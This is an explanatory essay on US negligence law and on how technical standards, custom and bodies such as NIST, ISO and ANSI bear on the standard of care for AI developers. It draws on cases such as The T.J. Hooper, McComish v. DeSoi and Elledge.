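# How technical standards bodies shape negligence and the standard of care for AI

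## Negligence and the bodies that write technical standards

Negligence is a civil wrong in which one person's failure to take reasonable care harms someone else. Technical standards are published documents that set out an agreed way to design, test or manage something, such as the wiring of a house or the risk controls of a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI). Several standards have covered AI since 2023. Most standards are not legally binding, but American courts consult them when deciding whether a defendant was careful enough. How much a standard matters in a lawsuit depends on what the injured person has to prove.

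### The elements of a negligence claim

Negligence is part of tort law, the rules under which an injured person (the plaintiff) sues whoever caused the injury (the defendant). In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed most of it case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) divides a negligence claim into four elements, all of which the plaintiff must ordinarily prove.

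- **Duty.** The defendant owed the plaintiff a legal obligation to take care. Motorists owe one to pedestrians and other drivers.
- **Breach.** The defendant fell below the standard of care, the level of care the law required. A driver who looks at a phone instead of the road has done so.
- **Damage.** The plaintiff suffered a harm that the law recognises. Personal injury and property damage count, but courts are much less willing to compensate lost revenue that comes without either.
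- **Causation.** The injury would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between them was direct enough that a court will hold the defendant responsible. Harm that nobody could have foreseen usually falls outside.

In California negligence cases, the judge decides whether a duty existed and formulates the standard of care, according to the authorities collected in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the instruction that judges read to juries. The jury then decides whether the defendant met that standard, unless the answer is so plain that reasonable people could not differ. In most cases, California courts have stated the standard only in very general terms, requiring the defendant to act as a reasonably prudent person would in like circumstances, because ordinary care in one setting may be carelessness in another.

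This reasonable person is an objective measure, and a defendant's sincere belief that his conduct was safe does not satisfy it. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) traces the idea to the 1837 English case *Vaughan v. Menlove*. The defendant had built a hayrick that his neighbours repeatedly told him was a fire risk. He disagreed, but the hay ignited by itself, the fire spread to nearby buildings, and the court held him liable. No written rule on stacking hay existed at the time, and the court measured him against what careful people around him knew and did.

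Jurors know roughly how a careful driver behaves but not how a careful engineer tests a pressure valve, so in technical cases each side calls expert witnesses to explain what a careful engineer would do. In federal courts the judge screens those experts' qualifications and methods before the jury hears them, a task the Supreme Court assigned to trial judges in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Technical standards often reach the jury through these witnesses, as when an expert testifies that an accepted protocol calls for a test the defendant skipped.

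### The Hand formula

The reasonable person test does not specify how much precaution is enough. The best-known answer comes from Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. On 4 January 1944, a tug's deckhand and a harbourmaster badly adjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges in New York harbour. Six barges broke loose, and one, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker whose propeller tore a hole near its bottom. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat. But its attendant had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier, nobody noticed the leak, and it sank with its cargo of flour.

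The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had also been careless, in leaving her unattended. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the gravity *L* of the injury if she did, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Failing to take a precaution is a breach when

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Hand applied the formula without figures, reasoning from the circumstances. Short January days, wartime haste, and the constant shunting of barges in and out all raised *P*, but an attendant "must go ashore at times". The court held only that, in those conditions, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, absent a good excuse, and so had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. It left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night.

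Suppose a timber yard collects sawdust beside a row of houses. Each year there is a 1 in 200 chance that the dust will catch fire and do $800,000 of damage to the neighbours, so the expected loss is 0.005 × $800,000 = $4,000 a year. A spark detector costs $1,500 a year to rent and maintain and would prevent three fires in four. It would save the neighbours an expected $3,000 a year, twice what it costs, so a yard that goes without one is in breach. Once the yard has a detector, a night watchman at $40,000 a year might prevent the remaining fires, but those account for only $1,000 of expected loss a year, so the yard is not negligent if it doesn't hire one. Each precaution has to be judged separately, by comparing its cost with the further harm it would prevent.

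Juries seldom see such exact numbers. The parties argue over how likely the fire was, how bad it would be, and how much the detector would cost, and the jury weighs the same three considerations without calculating them. A technical standard on dust control would help a neighbour who sues, because it would tend to show that people in the trade knew of the hazard and that a committee including sawmill owners thought the precaution affordable.

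### Strict product liability and regulatory enforcement

Suppose instead that the yard had installed a detector and it failed to sound because of a faulty sensor. A neighbour whose house burned could sue the manufacturer under strict product liability, which depends on the condition of the detector rather than the manufacturer's care. According to the Congressional Research Service, the plaintiff generally has to show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. One justification for strict liability is that a business is often better placed than its customers to bear the loss or insure against it. The neighbour could also sue the manufacturer for negligence, but would then have to prove that the company was careless in designing, making or supplying the detector. Evidence about its test programme would be central to that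 claim.

Courts generally apply negligence to intangible services and often reserve stricter rules for mass-produced physical goods, according to Fathom, a group that campaigns on AI governance. Software is hard to place in either category, and whether an AI system counts as a product can decide what a plaintiff must prove.

A regulator enforces rules that it or a legislature wrote in advance, and it can inspect, order changes or impose a fine before anyone is hurt. Fines go to the state, whereas tort damages go to the injured person. Tort law applies after the harm, when a court judges past conduct against a standard of care that nobody had spelled out for that situation. Fathom objects that this suits AI badly because lay jurors may have to decide whether a developer chose sensible tests ten years earlier, in a field that has since changed beyond recognition. The objection has some force,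 and it explains much of the interest in technical standards, which specialists write before an accident happens.

### What standards bodies are

Thousands of organisations write technical standards. The Penn Program on Regulation's *A Primer on Voluntary Codes and Standards* (2022) describes the American ones as nongovernmental, with committees made up of industry representatives, academics, other interested people and sometimes officials. A few organisations produce most of the standards relevant to AI and negligence.

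| Body | What it is | What it writes or does |
|---|---|---|
| NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology) | An agency of the US Department of Commerce, with no power to regulate AI developers | Voluntary guidance, including frameworks for cybersecurity and AI risk |
| ISO (International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (International Electrotechnical Commission) | Two Geneva organisations that work through national members | International technical standards, including joint ones on AI |
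| ANSI (American National Standards Institute) | A private non-profit, and the US member of ISO | Accredits American standards bodies and sets rules for their procedures |
| ASTM International | A private membership organisation | Test methods and specifications for materials and consumer goods |
| UL (originally Underwriters Laboratories) | A private safety organisation with an affiliated testing company | Safety requirements for electrical and other products |
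| NFPA (National Fire Protection Association) | A private non-profit | Fire and building safety codes, including the National Electrical Code |
| SAE International | An association of vehicle and aerospace engineers | Vehicle specifications, including the levels of driving automation |
| IEEE (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers) | A professional society | Electronics and computing protocols, including Wi-Fi |
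| CEN and CENELEC | The European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation | European technical standards, some at the European Commission's request |

NIST staff write the agency's frameworks after workshops and public comment, and no committee of outside interests votes on the text. Most of the other bodies produce consensus standards, which a committee of interested parties adopts under set procedures for comment and voting. ANSI's "essential requirements" are rules meant to keep those procedures fair. ANSI accreditation is therefore evidence of how a committee reached its decision, but much weaker evidence that the decision was a good one.

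Many technical standards have nothing to do with safety. Hurwitz and Lu give the example of the PDF file format, which the software company Adobe released in 1993 and submitted to ISO in 2007 so that it could become an open international standard. Nobody has to use it, but voluntary standards can become binding if a contract requires them or a government writes them into law. American federal and state agencies have written tens of thousands of their provisions into law, according to the Penn Program on Regulation.

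### How a consensus standard gets written and revised

The National Electrical Code, which NFPA publishes and many American states adopt as law, is a full-scale example of this process. According to the timetable in the RV Industry Association's *2029 NEC Revision Cycle*, NFPA accepted proposals for the 2026 edition from anyone between January and September 2023. Panels of committee members met in January 2024 to review them, voted by ballot in March, and published a first draft in July. The public then had seven weeks to comment. The panels met again in October, voted again in December, and published a second draft in March 2025. Objectors could still give notice of a motion to amend at NFPA's annual meeting that June. NFPA released the Code in August 2025, about thirty-two months after it began accepting proposals.

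In *Download*, its guide to the changes, the trade magazine EC&M counted 3,933 public proposals, 1,800 comments and 63 certified motions to amend. Government officials also contributed. Minnesota's labour department submitted about forty proposals, and the committee accepted many of them, according to the Minnesota DLI's *NEC 2026 adoption review* minutes (2025). By the end of September 2025, NFPA was taking proposals for the 2029 edition.

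States often adopt new editions of the National Electrical Code (NEC) well after publication. EC&M's *Unpacking Key Revisions to the 2026 NEC* reported that on 1 October 2025 only twenty states had finished moving to the previous edition, from 2023. A few still used the 2017 edition, and one was only then replacing the 2008 edition.

International technical standards take a similar route, with countries casting the votes under ISO/IEC's *Directives, Part 1* (2026). A proposal for new work goes to a twelve-week ballot of the countries that take an active part in the relevant committee. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four or five must promise experts. Those experts draft the text in a working group. ISO explains that they act as individuals, not as national delegates. The draft goes to the committee for at least eight weeks of comment, then to every national member for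 a twelve-week vote. If the committee then makes technical changes, there is a final six-week vote. To pass either vote, a text needs two-thirds of the committee's active members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against.

The three ballots and the comment period take thirty-eight weeks at their default lengths, not counting drafting, and a committee can extend the comment period from eight weeks to sixteen. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the final vote within thirty-six months, though a committee can obtain one extension of up to a year. They define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership judges whether consensus exists. Because consensus does not require unanimity, a determined minority can delay a text but cannot veto it.

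The first edition of a standard comes up for review within five years. The committee may then revise it, withdraw it, or confirm it unchanged for up to twelve more years. For a subject that is still developing, a committee can publish a Technical Specification, which skips the twelve-week vote of all national members. Even so, these intervals suit wiring better than AI, where a testing method can be out of date within months.

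### Two meanings of "standard"

Lawyers and engineers mean different things by "standard". In negligence law, the standard of care is what a reasonable person would have done. It has almost no fixed content, and a jury works out what it required after the event, for one defendant and one accident. A technical standard is a numbered document whose text a committee agreed on in advance for a whole industry. An engineer who says that a product "met the standard" means that it passed certain tests or that its maker followed certain procedures. The court decides separately whether the maker took reasonable care.

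Good sources give quite different impressions of how closely technical standards match the legal standard of care. The Penn Program on Regulation says that voluntary codes can determine the standard of care in tort cases, especially those about products. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported decisions on technology and found that following a technical standard almost never settles a case in the defendant's favour, and that departing from one is rarely enough on its own to make a defendant liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand refused to let an industry's own habits define reasonable care. It is even harder to say how, and how strongly, voluntary standards affect the general duty of care for AI, because the standards have arrived before there is much experience of accidents to base them on.

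## Why common practice does not settle what is reasonable

Defendants accused of carelessness often answer that they did what everyone else in their trade does. Lawyers call this common practice custom, whether or not anyone has written it down. Outside medicine, American courts treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may still find that the whole trade was careless. Judges developed this rule for unwritten practices, and it now covers most published technical standards too.

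A technical standard may describe what most firms already do, or it may require something that few of them do yet. AI standards are mostly ahead of practice. Hurwitz and Lu give the example of ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems. A standard can also fall behind practice during the long gaps between revisions. A developer could follow every clause of a standard and still test less than its competitors, or ignore the standard and test more.

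### *The T.J. Hooper*

On 7 March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Hampton Roads, Virginia, each towing three barges loaded with coal. Around midnight on the 8th, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. The next day an easterly gale caught them near Atlantic City, and on the 10th the last barge in each tow sank after its crew had got off. The owners of the coal sued the barge owner, and both made claims against the owner of the tugs.

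A naval station at Arlington broadcast weather forecasts twice a day. Four other tugs that had left at about the same time as the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* put into the breakwater. In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp* (1931), the trial judge, Coxe, concluded from the testimony of three of their captains that they had stopped because of radio reports. The *Hooper* had a radio that barely worked, and the *Montrose* had a home-made one that was no better. Both sets belonged to the captains. One captain admitted that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard the forecast, and the other admitted that he quite likely would have.

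No statute required a radio on this kind of tug, so Coxe looked at what other tugs did. A captain called by the tug owner testified that 90 per cent of coastwise tugs carried one. Captains personally owned many of those sets, but Coxe found that their use amounted "almost to a universal practice" and held that the owner had a duty to supply working sets. On his view of the facts, the owner's tugs had fallen short of custom.

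Judge Learned Hand upheld the result on appeal but described the practice differently. In the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), he found that only one company equipped its tugs with radios. The others relied on their crews for them, so there was no general custom among owners. Hand held that this did not excuse the defendant, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and courts must in the end decide what care requires. A receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and it could warn a slow tow of dangers its crew could not otherwise learn about.

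Hand did not need so broad a rule to decide the case. Some tugs had radios and others did not, so he could simply say that the more careful owners were right. Strictly, the ruling was also about seaworthiness, the maritime duty to send out a vessel fit for its work, but later courts have often cited it in ordinary negligence cases.

The legal scholar Richard Epstein argued in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992) that custom already favoured radios, which makes the case a poor example of a court overruling a backward industry. The trial testimony supports him and contradicts the way people often retell the case. For instance, *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) says that tugs commonly went without a working radio, and uses the case to argue that voluntary AI frameworks could carry legal weight. That conclusion doesn't depend on the detail about radios, because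 Hand's rule has long applied well beyond the facts of the case.

The disagreement between the two judges shows that whether a court finds a custom can depend on how it describes the practice. Coxe counted the radios on board, while Hand counted the owners who paid for them. In an AI case, a developer might prove that its competitors all test for dangerous behaviour before release, and the plaintiff might reply that most of them give outside testers several weeks to do it. Both descriptions could be accurate, but they would support different verdicts.

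### Safety glass and the modern rule

Judge Fuchsberg, writing for New York's highest court in *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), explained more fully why custom counts. In July 1976 a sliding glass door shattered and severely cut Vincent Trimarco as he was getting out of his bath. The door was ordinary glass, which looked the same as tempered safety glass. An expert testified that shatterproof glazing had been common in bathroom enclosures since the early 1950s. The landlord's managing agent agreed that, since at least 1965, landlords who replaced a shower door had customarily used plastic or safety glass. The jury set damages at $400,000, less 40 per cent for Trimarco's own carelessness.

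An intermediate court dismissed the claim because nobody had warned the landlord about the door. The higher court disagreed and held that the evidence of custom was enough for a jury to find negligence. But it ordered a new trial because the trial judge had told the jury about a 1972 statute. That statute required safety glass only in new installations, so it did not protect this tenant. The statute took its test for safety glass from an ANSI standard, and these written rules came about two decades after the custom.

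Fuchsberg explained that a custom reflects the experience of many people, shows that a precaution is practical, and gives others in the trade a chance to learn of it. It need not be universal, as long as it is well enough defined that the defendant knew of it or should have. But customs vary in quality, so the jury has to decide whether the custom was itself reasonable. Landlords used safety glass when they were replacing a door anyway, so the jury also had to decide whether a careful landlord would have removed an old door that was still intact.

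The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises this area of law in its Restatements, which are not binding but are often followed by courts. Under section 13 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, complying with custom is evidence that a defendant was not negligent, and departing from it in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but a jury may find otherwise in either case. According to *What Does Law Have to Do With It?* (Kritchevsky, 2018), the official comments treat private organisations' standards and government agencies' recommendations the same way. An ISO standard or a NIST framework would therefore count as this kind of evidence, if the court admits it.

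Courts were once more willing to treat a breach of custom as conclusive proof of negligence. Kritchevsky traces the phrase "negligence per se", which lawyers now use for breaches of safety statutes, to an 1841 Pennsylvania case in which a ship had anchored at night in a busy river without the customary warning light. No law required the light, but the court held that leaving it out was negligence in itself. Judges later became more reluctant to take such questions away from juries, because circumstances vary so much between accidents.

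### How much weight custom deserves

One reason to defer to custom is that firms with years of experience have usually seen what goes wrong, and they know what each precaution costs. Custom also gives firms fair notice, because they can find out in advance what their competitors do but not what a jury will think. And jurors can more easily decide whether an engineer ran the usual tests than whether those tests were good enough.

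These arguments assume the trade has good reasons to be careful. Competition can discourage care, because a firm that pays for an extra safeguard may lose business to one that doesn't, and if every firm leaves it out, no custom of using it develops. A rule that made custom conclusive would then protect them all and remove one of the main pressures to improve. The experience argument is also weak for a new technology, because the worst accidents may not have happened yet.

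Custom is also a weaker guide to reasonable care when the victims are strangers to the business that injured them, as many accident victims are. Customers can pay more for a safer service or go elsewhere, so a custom between businesses and their customers may reflect a bargain that suits both. The coal owners in *The T.J. Hooper* had at least some influence of this kind, through their contracts with the barge company that hired the tugs. Epstein has defended custom most strongly for parties who have a contract, though in *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe* he still supported relying on it in a wide range of tort cases. Bederman (2012), in *Torts*, adds that the person who causes an injury and the person who suffers it usually share no community whose values a court could apply. If a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, for example, the patients had no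 say in how the developer tested the model.

The case against treating custom as conclusive is strong when the injured person is a stranger. That doesn't mean courts should ignore custom or overrule it lightly. In *Sullivan v. Vernay Products* (1996), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, warned against finding, without good reason, that a whole trade has fallen short of reasonable care. A plaintiff who makes that claim has to identify a precaution the trade neglected and show that it was worth taking.

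Often the best evidence for a precaution is that somebody already takes it. Kenneth Abraham's *Custom, Noncustomary Practice, and Negligence* (2009) discusses precautions that some firms take but the trade as a whole does not. Such a practice can show that the precaution is feasible and roughly what it costs, and it gives the jury an actual practice to compare with the defendant's, though it cannot show what is normal. The firm that takes the precaution may also face greater risks than the defendant, or may have adopted it for reasons unrelated to safety. Still, Hand relied on this kind of evidence, and it seems the most likely kind in AI cases, where developers' methods differ and change quickly.

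### The medical exception

Traditionally, a doctor who did what other doctors customarily did had met the standard of care, and the jury could not decide that the custom was too low. Tug owners and landlords do not have this privilege. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, writes that American doctors were subject to the ordinary rule at the start of the twentieth century and gained the privilege as their social status rose. Courts reasoned that lay jurors were not competent to condemn a treatment that most doctors used, and that doctors could be trusted to put their patients' interests before their own income.

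Some courts defer to medical custom even without evidence that it works. In 2017 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a decision on the basis that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective". Peters objects that this deference protects obsolete medicine. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict control of blood sugar reduces the complications of diabetes, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of annual tests. Many doctors also have financial interests in the treatments they recommend. Custom is also hard to prove, because an expert witness rarely knows what proportion of doctors would have acted as the defendant did.

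Peters also disputes that juries are unfit to judge doctors. Several studies have compared verdicts with the views of independent medical reviewers. Doctors won about half of the trials that reviewers thought the patient should have won, and 70 to 80 per cent of those they considered a toss-up. When reviewers thought the patient's case was weak, juries disagreed with them 10 to 20 per cent of the time, less often than reviewers typically disagree with each other. Only some disputes reach trial, so these figures may not describe malpractice claims in general, but they give little support to the fear that jurors punish doctors for treatments they don't understand.

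Even where custom sets the standard of care, the law can change what doctors do. Hurwitz and Lu describe doctors' caution about X-rays after Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated them in 1895. Courts began admitting X-ray photographs as evidence within two years, and surgeons soon received advice to take them in difficult cases, if only to protect themselves in a lawsuit. X-rays became standard practice partly because they were so useful in court.

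The best-known case in which a court overrode medical custom is *Helling v. Carey*, which the Washington Supreme Court decided in 1974. A thirty-two-year-old woman had lost much of her sight to glaucoma before her ophthalmologists tested her eye pressure. Their profession did not routinely test patients under forty, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, without leaving the question to a jury, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

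The decision looks less obvious once one counts everyone who would need the test. If the test cost $10, finding one case among 25,000 patients would cost $250,000, plus the cost of following up false alarms. Saving someone's sight may well be worth that, but it depends on how accurate the test is and how well early treatment works, which an appeal court considering one patient is badly placed to determine. Few courts have followed *Helling*, which shows the danger of judging a precaution only by the case in which it would have helped.

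Clinical guidelines offer a more systematic way to question custom. Medical societies and public agencies write them to recommend treatments based on research, which makes them the nearest thing in medicine to a technical standard. They often recommend treatments before doctors commonly use them, and Peters cites studies in which nearly half of doctors did not follow them. Under a strict custom rule, a doctor who ignored a sound guideline could defend himself by showing that most of his colleagues ignored it too. But guidelines vary in quality, and a court that deferred to all of them would only move its trust from practising doctors to guideline committees.

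Many states had already weakened the rule that customary practice sets the standard of care for doctors before the American Law Institute took up the subject. Peters counted twelve states that had expressly rejected the rule by 2000 and nine more that asked what a reasonable doctor would do. In May 2024, the institute's members approved a restatement of medical malpractice law (*Torts*, 2024). Section 5 defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. Under this definition, what doctors usually do remains important evidence, but a patient can argue that doctors themselves regard a common practice as incompetent.

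The wording was a compromise. According to Peters, an early draft would have presumed that custom set the standard of care, and critics on the plaintiffs' side objected strongly. The drafters removed the presumption but kept a comment that prevailing practices are usually competent. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), in the medical journal *JAMA*, notes that the restatement also supports the use of evidence-based guidelines but leaves open how courts should handle differences in their quality. States may adopt the new definition at different speeds or not at all, and many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

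### Whether AI engineers could claim the same deference

An AI developer facing a negligence claim might want courts to defer to professional custom, as they once did for doctors. Its engineers do specialised work that jurors cannot easily assess, and experts disagree about the right methods. If courts deferred, the developer could defend its safety testing by showing that other competent engineers test the same way, and a jury could not find that they all should have done more.

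Courts have not let other fields set their own standard of care merely because their work is technically difficult. Peters cites *Rossell v. Volkswagen* (1985), in which the Arizona Supreme Court explained why doctors could set their own standard and automotive engineers could not. The court trusted doctors, but not car designers, to put public protection ahead of profit. AI engineers are more like automotive engineers than doctors. Most work for companies that compete to release products, and they have no personal relationship with the people their systems might harm.

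Courts have also been reluctant to treat computing as a profession. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court in New Jersey refused to create a tort of computer malpractice. The customer wanted the seller treated as a professional, hoping this would impose a higher duty on it. An AI developer would want professional status for itself because that status can also protect a defendant whose methods its peers accept.

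The most developed argument for treating programmers as professionals comes from the legal scholar Bryan Choi, who first made it for conventional software. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi argues that courts should defer to customary care where a service is essential, the possible harm is severe, and nobody can define a uniform duty of care. Choi does not require practitioners to be licensed. Choi thinks software meets these conditions because society depends on it and experts disagree about how to write it safely. Under a malpractice rule, courts would accept a range of methods and hold programmers liable only if they fell below minimum competence.

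Choi does not think AI qualifies for the malpractice standard yet. When Choi was writing, society could still do without most AI services, so there was less reason to worry that liability would make them scarce. Choi also expected deep learning methods to be more uniform than those of ordinary programming, which could make it easier for experts to agree on a baseline. The article therefore recommends strict liability at first, followed by ordinary negligence where experts agree and the malpractice standard where the work still calls for professional judgment. The argument about scarcity has weakened as more people come to depend on AI, and it is far from clear whether the prediction about uniform methods holds for safety testing.

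In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma proposes building the profession first. Engineers would need a licence to work on commercial AI products, and they would develop shared technical standards and discipline one another. This would answer some of the doubts about trust, because an engineer who could lose a licence would have a reason to refuse an employer who wanted to skip a test. Other doubts would remain, because executives make most decisions about how much testing to pay for and when to release a model, and a licence for engineers would not bind the company.

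Deferring to custom would also require proving what the custom is. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a "custom" might be the habits of four or five competitors, and a majority practice could become a minority one if a single company changed course. Kierans and colleagues complain that outsiders can see little of many laboratories' testing procedures. Expert witnesses would have to rely on published descriptions, documents disclosed under court order, or their own experience inside one of the companies. Experts already struggle to say what is customary in medicine, which has hundreds of thousands of practitioners and a large research literature.

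For now, the ordinary rule in section 13 fits AI development better than the medical exception does. If a state began to treat AI engineers as professionals, its courts might well borrow the 2024 definition for doctors instead of the older custom rule. A developer that skipped a test would then need expert evidence that competent engineers regarded the remaining tests as good enough, because proof that its competitors skipped the same test would not be sufficient.

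## How a published standard becomes evidence in court

A jury can consider a technical standard only if one side offers it as evidence and the judge admits it. Most American courts now accept that a voluntary standard can be evidence about reasonable care, though defendants have often argued that it proves nothing because nobody had to follow it. A judge can still exclude a standard if a party discloses it too late or if it was written for a different kind of machine.

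### Discovery and the choice of expert

During discovery, before trial, each side must hand over relevant documents and disclose what its experts will say. A plaintiff suing a manufacturer will usually ask for the manufacturer's test records, internal policies and purchasing specifications. These can be more useful than the published standard because they may show that the manufacturer already relied on it.

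A party that wants to use a technical standard must also disclose it in time. *Fillingane v. Siemens Energy & Automation, Inc.* (Mississippi Court of Appeals, 2002) concerned a paint shop that burned in 1993 after a circuit breaker failed to trip. The owner and the insurers sued the manufacturer and had to prove that it knew, or should have known, of the defect when it made the breaker in 1974. Their lawyers wanted to use a 1975 IEEE standard but did not produce it until around noon on the last day of trial, and the judge excluded it. The appeal court agreed, even though the plaintiffs had disclosed a 1986 revision with the same relevant wording, because the manufacturer would have needed an expert to respond to the older document immediately.

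Choosing the right expert is just as important, because someone has to tell the jury what the standard is, who uses it and whether the defendant's product met it. In 2014, New Jersey's highest court considered a claim about the inspection of fire sprinklers. According to the summary from New Jersey Courts, the court found the relevant codes especially complex and the inspector's work beyond an average juror's knowledge.

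The expert in *Fillingane* was a thirty-five-year-old professor of electrical engineering who helped write IEEE standards. He had not studied the standards in force in the early 1970s, so he tried to infer what the industry knew then from one that IEEE approved in 1980. That standard was probably finished by mid-1978, and IEEE revised its standards every five years, so he concluded that the industry probably knew of the problem in 1973. The court replied that knowing the revision cycle was not the same as knowing the standards, and that he could have fixed this by reading the old ones. A trial in 2032 over an AI model released in 2026 would likewise need an expert who had studied the standards in force in 2026.

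### The hearsay objection

The opposing party may object that a technical standard is hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it says is true. Courts distrust hearsay because nobody can cross-examine whoever made the statement, and the members of a committee that finished its work years ago are rarely in court.

The best-known answer to this objection is the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *McComish v. DeSoi* (1964). In June 1958, workers at a paper mill were using a crane and a wire sling to move part of a paper-making machine. A cable slipped out of its clips and the load fell, killing Robert McComish and injuring Robert Toman. The machine's manufacturer, Beloit Iron Works, had designed the sling, and one of its engineers had supervised the two men who built it. The builders had mistakenly used 5/8-inch cable instead of 3/4-inch, and had fastened each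 end with two 3/4-inch clips.

The plaintiffs' expert compared the sling with five manuals, one for a commercial brand of wire rope and four from the armed forces. The commercial manual called for three clips and the military ones for four, but all five required clips smaller than 3/4 inch on that cable, so the sling met none of the five standards. The jury awarded $160,000 for McComish's death and $16,500 to Toman. An intermediate court ordered a new trial against Beloit because it considered the manuals hearsay.

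The state's highest court restored the verdicts. It reasoned that a treatise is usually one expert's opinion, while a safety code ordinarily represents a consensus in a significant part of an industry. The plaintiffs had offered the manuals alongside expert testimony to illustrate how experienced people usually assembled such a sling, not as law or scientific truth. The court stressed that this use was limited, because an industry's usual practice may not be the practice it should follow.

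This reasoning suits a committee's code better than the manuals in the case, since the court did not examine how the manuals were written. The court had other reasons to trust them. An expert called by Beloit's side recognised three of them as authorities, and a state safety inspector testified, without objection, that his opinion matched the codes of two national bodies, including the predecessor of ANSI. The reasoning could also fit a NIST framework poorly, since no outside committee votes on its text. *McComish* suggests that a court would probably admit the framework anyway if experts agreed that people in the field relied on it.

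Courts had reached similar results long before 1964. The Supreme Court of New Jersey cited a 1907 Texas decision that admitted a railway association's rules for building cars, and a 1929 Alabama case in which a witness called the National Electrical Code the "interior wireman's Bible". It also acknowledged that courts in some other states still excluded safety codes as hearsay.

Federal courts now have two further ways around the hearsay objection. Under Rule 803(18) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert can read the jury a passage from a reliable publication, but the jury does not receive the publication as an exhibit. Under Rule 703, an expert can base an opinion on inadmissible material if other experts in the field would reasonably rely on it. The hearsay rule therefore seldom prevents an expert from using a technical standard, but it may determine whether jurors can take the text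 into deliberations. The court in *McComish* left that choice to trial judges, and added that an opponent who had no warning must get time to check the rest of the document for qualifications.

### Relevance without adoption

Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less likely. This is a low threshold, and a technical standard can meet it even if it does not bind the defendant.

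In *Hansen v. Abrasive Engineering and Mfg* (1993), a case decided by the Supreme Court of Oregon, a worker lost most of his left hand when a sanding machine's belt caught his glove. He had been cleaning the machine while its belts were running, as his employer had taught him. He argued that the manufacturer should have fitted the guards described in ANSI standards and in federal and state workplace safety rules. The trial judge excluded the workplace rules because they bound employers and not manufacturers, but admitted the ANSI standards even though they were only advisory. The jury found the worker 60 per cent at fault, and he lost.

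Oregon's highest court ordered a new trial and held that both the ANSI standards and the workplace rules were admissible. The standards might represent a consensus about what a reasonable person in the industry would do. The workplace rules were relevant for the same reason, since the manufacturer had designed the machine for factories that had to obey them. Other courts disagree about workplace rules. Hurwitz and Lu describe a 2005 Wisconsin decision, *Noskowiak v. Bobst*, that treated them as irrelevant and misleading in a claim against a manufacturer.

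Two South Carolina decisions dealt with a defendant who had never adopted the technical standards at issue. In December 1994, nine-year-old Ginger Sierra slipped while walking across monkey bars at her primary school and broke her leg so badly that surgeons later removed growth plates from both legs. The bars had originally stood above a bench where children were meant to lie and pull themselves along. Some children climbed on top instead, so in 1991 the principal had a sales representative with no engineering training lower the bars and remove the bench. Children kept walking across the top, but nobody added handrails or a rough surface.

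In *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000), a mother sued a school district after her daughter was hurt on playground bars. Her expert wanted to compare the bars with an ASTM standard and with playground guidelines from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency. The trial judge refused to allow this because the documents were not binding and the district had not adopted them, and the jury found for the district. The South Carolina Court of Appeals reversed. It explained that proof of adoption might be necessary for negligence per se, but not when a party offers the document only as evidence of reasonable care.

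The South Carolina Supreme Court agreed in *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2002). It found that the expert had laid a sufficient foundation by testifying that the documents were in force at the time of the accident and applied to any group that provided playground equipment for public use. The district's purchasing coordinator had testified that it normally required new equipment to meet them. The court also cited a Pennsylvania case, *Walheim v. Kirkpatrick* (1982), that admitted trampoline standards even though the defendants had not known about them. Under that reasoning, a small AI company could not exclude a well-known testing standard merely by showing that its engineers had never read it.

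The trial judge in *Elledge* let the expert testify that the playground fell short of the industry's safety standards, as long as he did not name them. One dissenting justice thought the standards themselves would have added nothing to this testimony. The majority replied that an objective published text would have greatly strengthened the expert's opinion. The majority has the better argument, because jurors know that each side pays its own expert, and a text written before the accident gives them something to check the expert against.

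Outside court, the Municipal Association of South Carolina cites the ruling in advice urging towns to inspect their playgrounds against the published guidelines. The guidelines remain voluntary, but if a town ignores them, a jury may hear about it.

### Whether the document fits the defendant and the risk

The dissenting justice in *Elledge* had a stronger point about whether the guidelines fit the case. The expert had said that the district should have had procedures for upgrading old equipment, but he had not explicitly said that the guidelines covered upgrades, and he told the district's lawyer that he did not want to discuss them. The majority inferred that rules for playground safety must logically include maintenance. This generous reading might have failed if the documents had exempted existing equipment. A Pennsylvania court had excluded a building code in a suit against a school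 because Philadelphia had exempted older buildings when it adopted the code.

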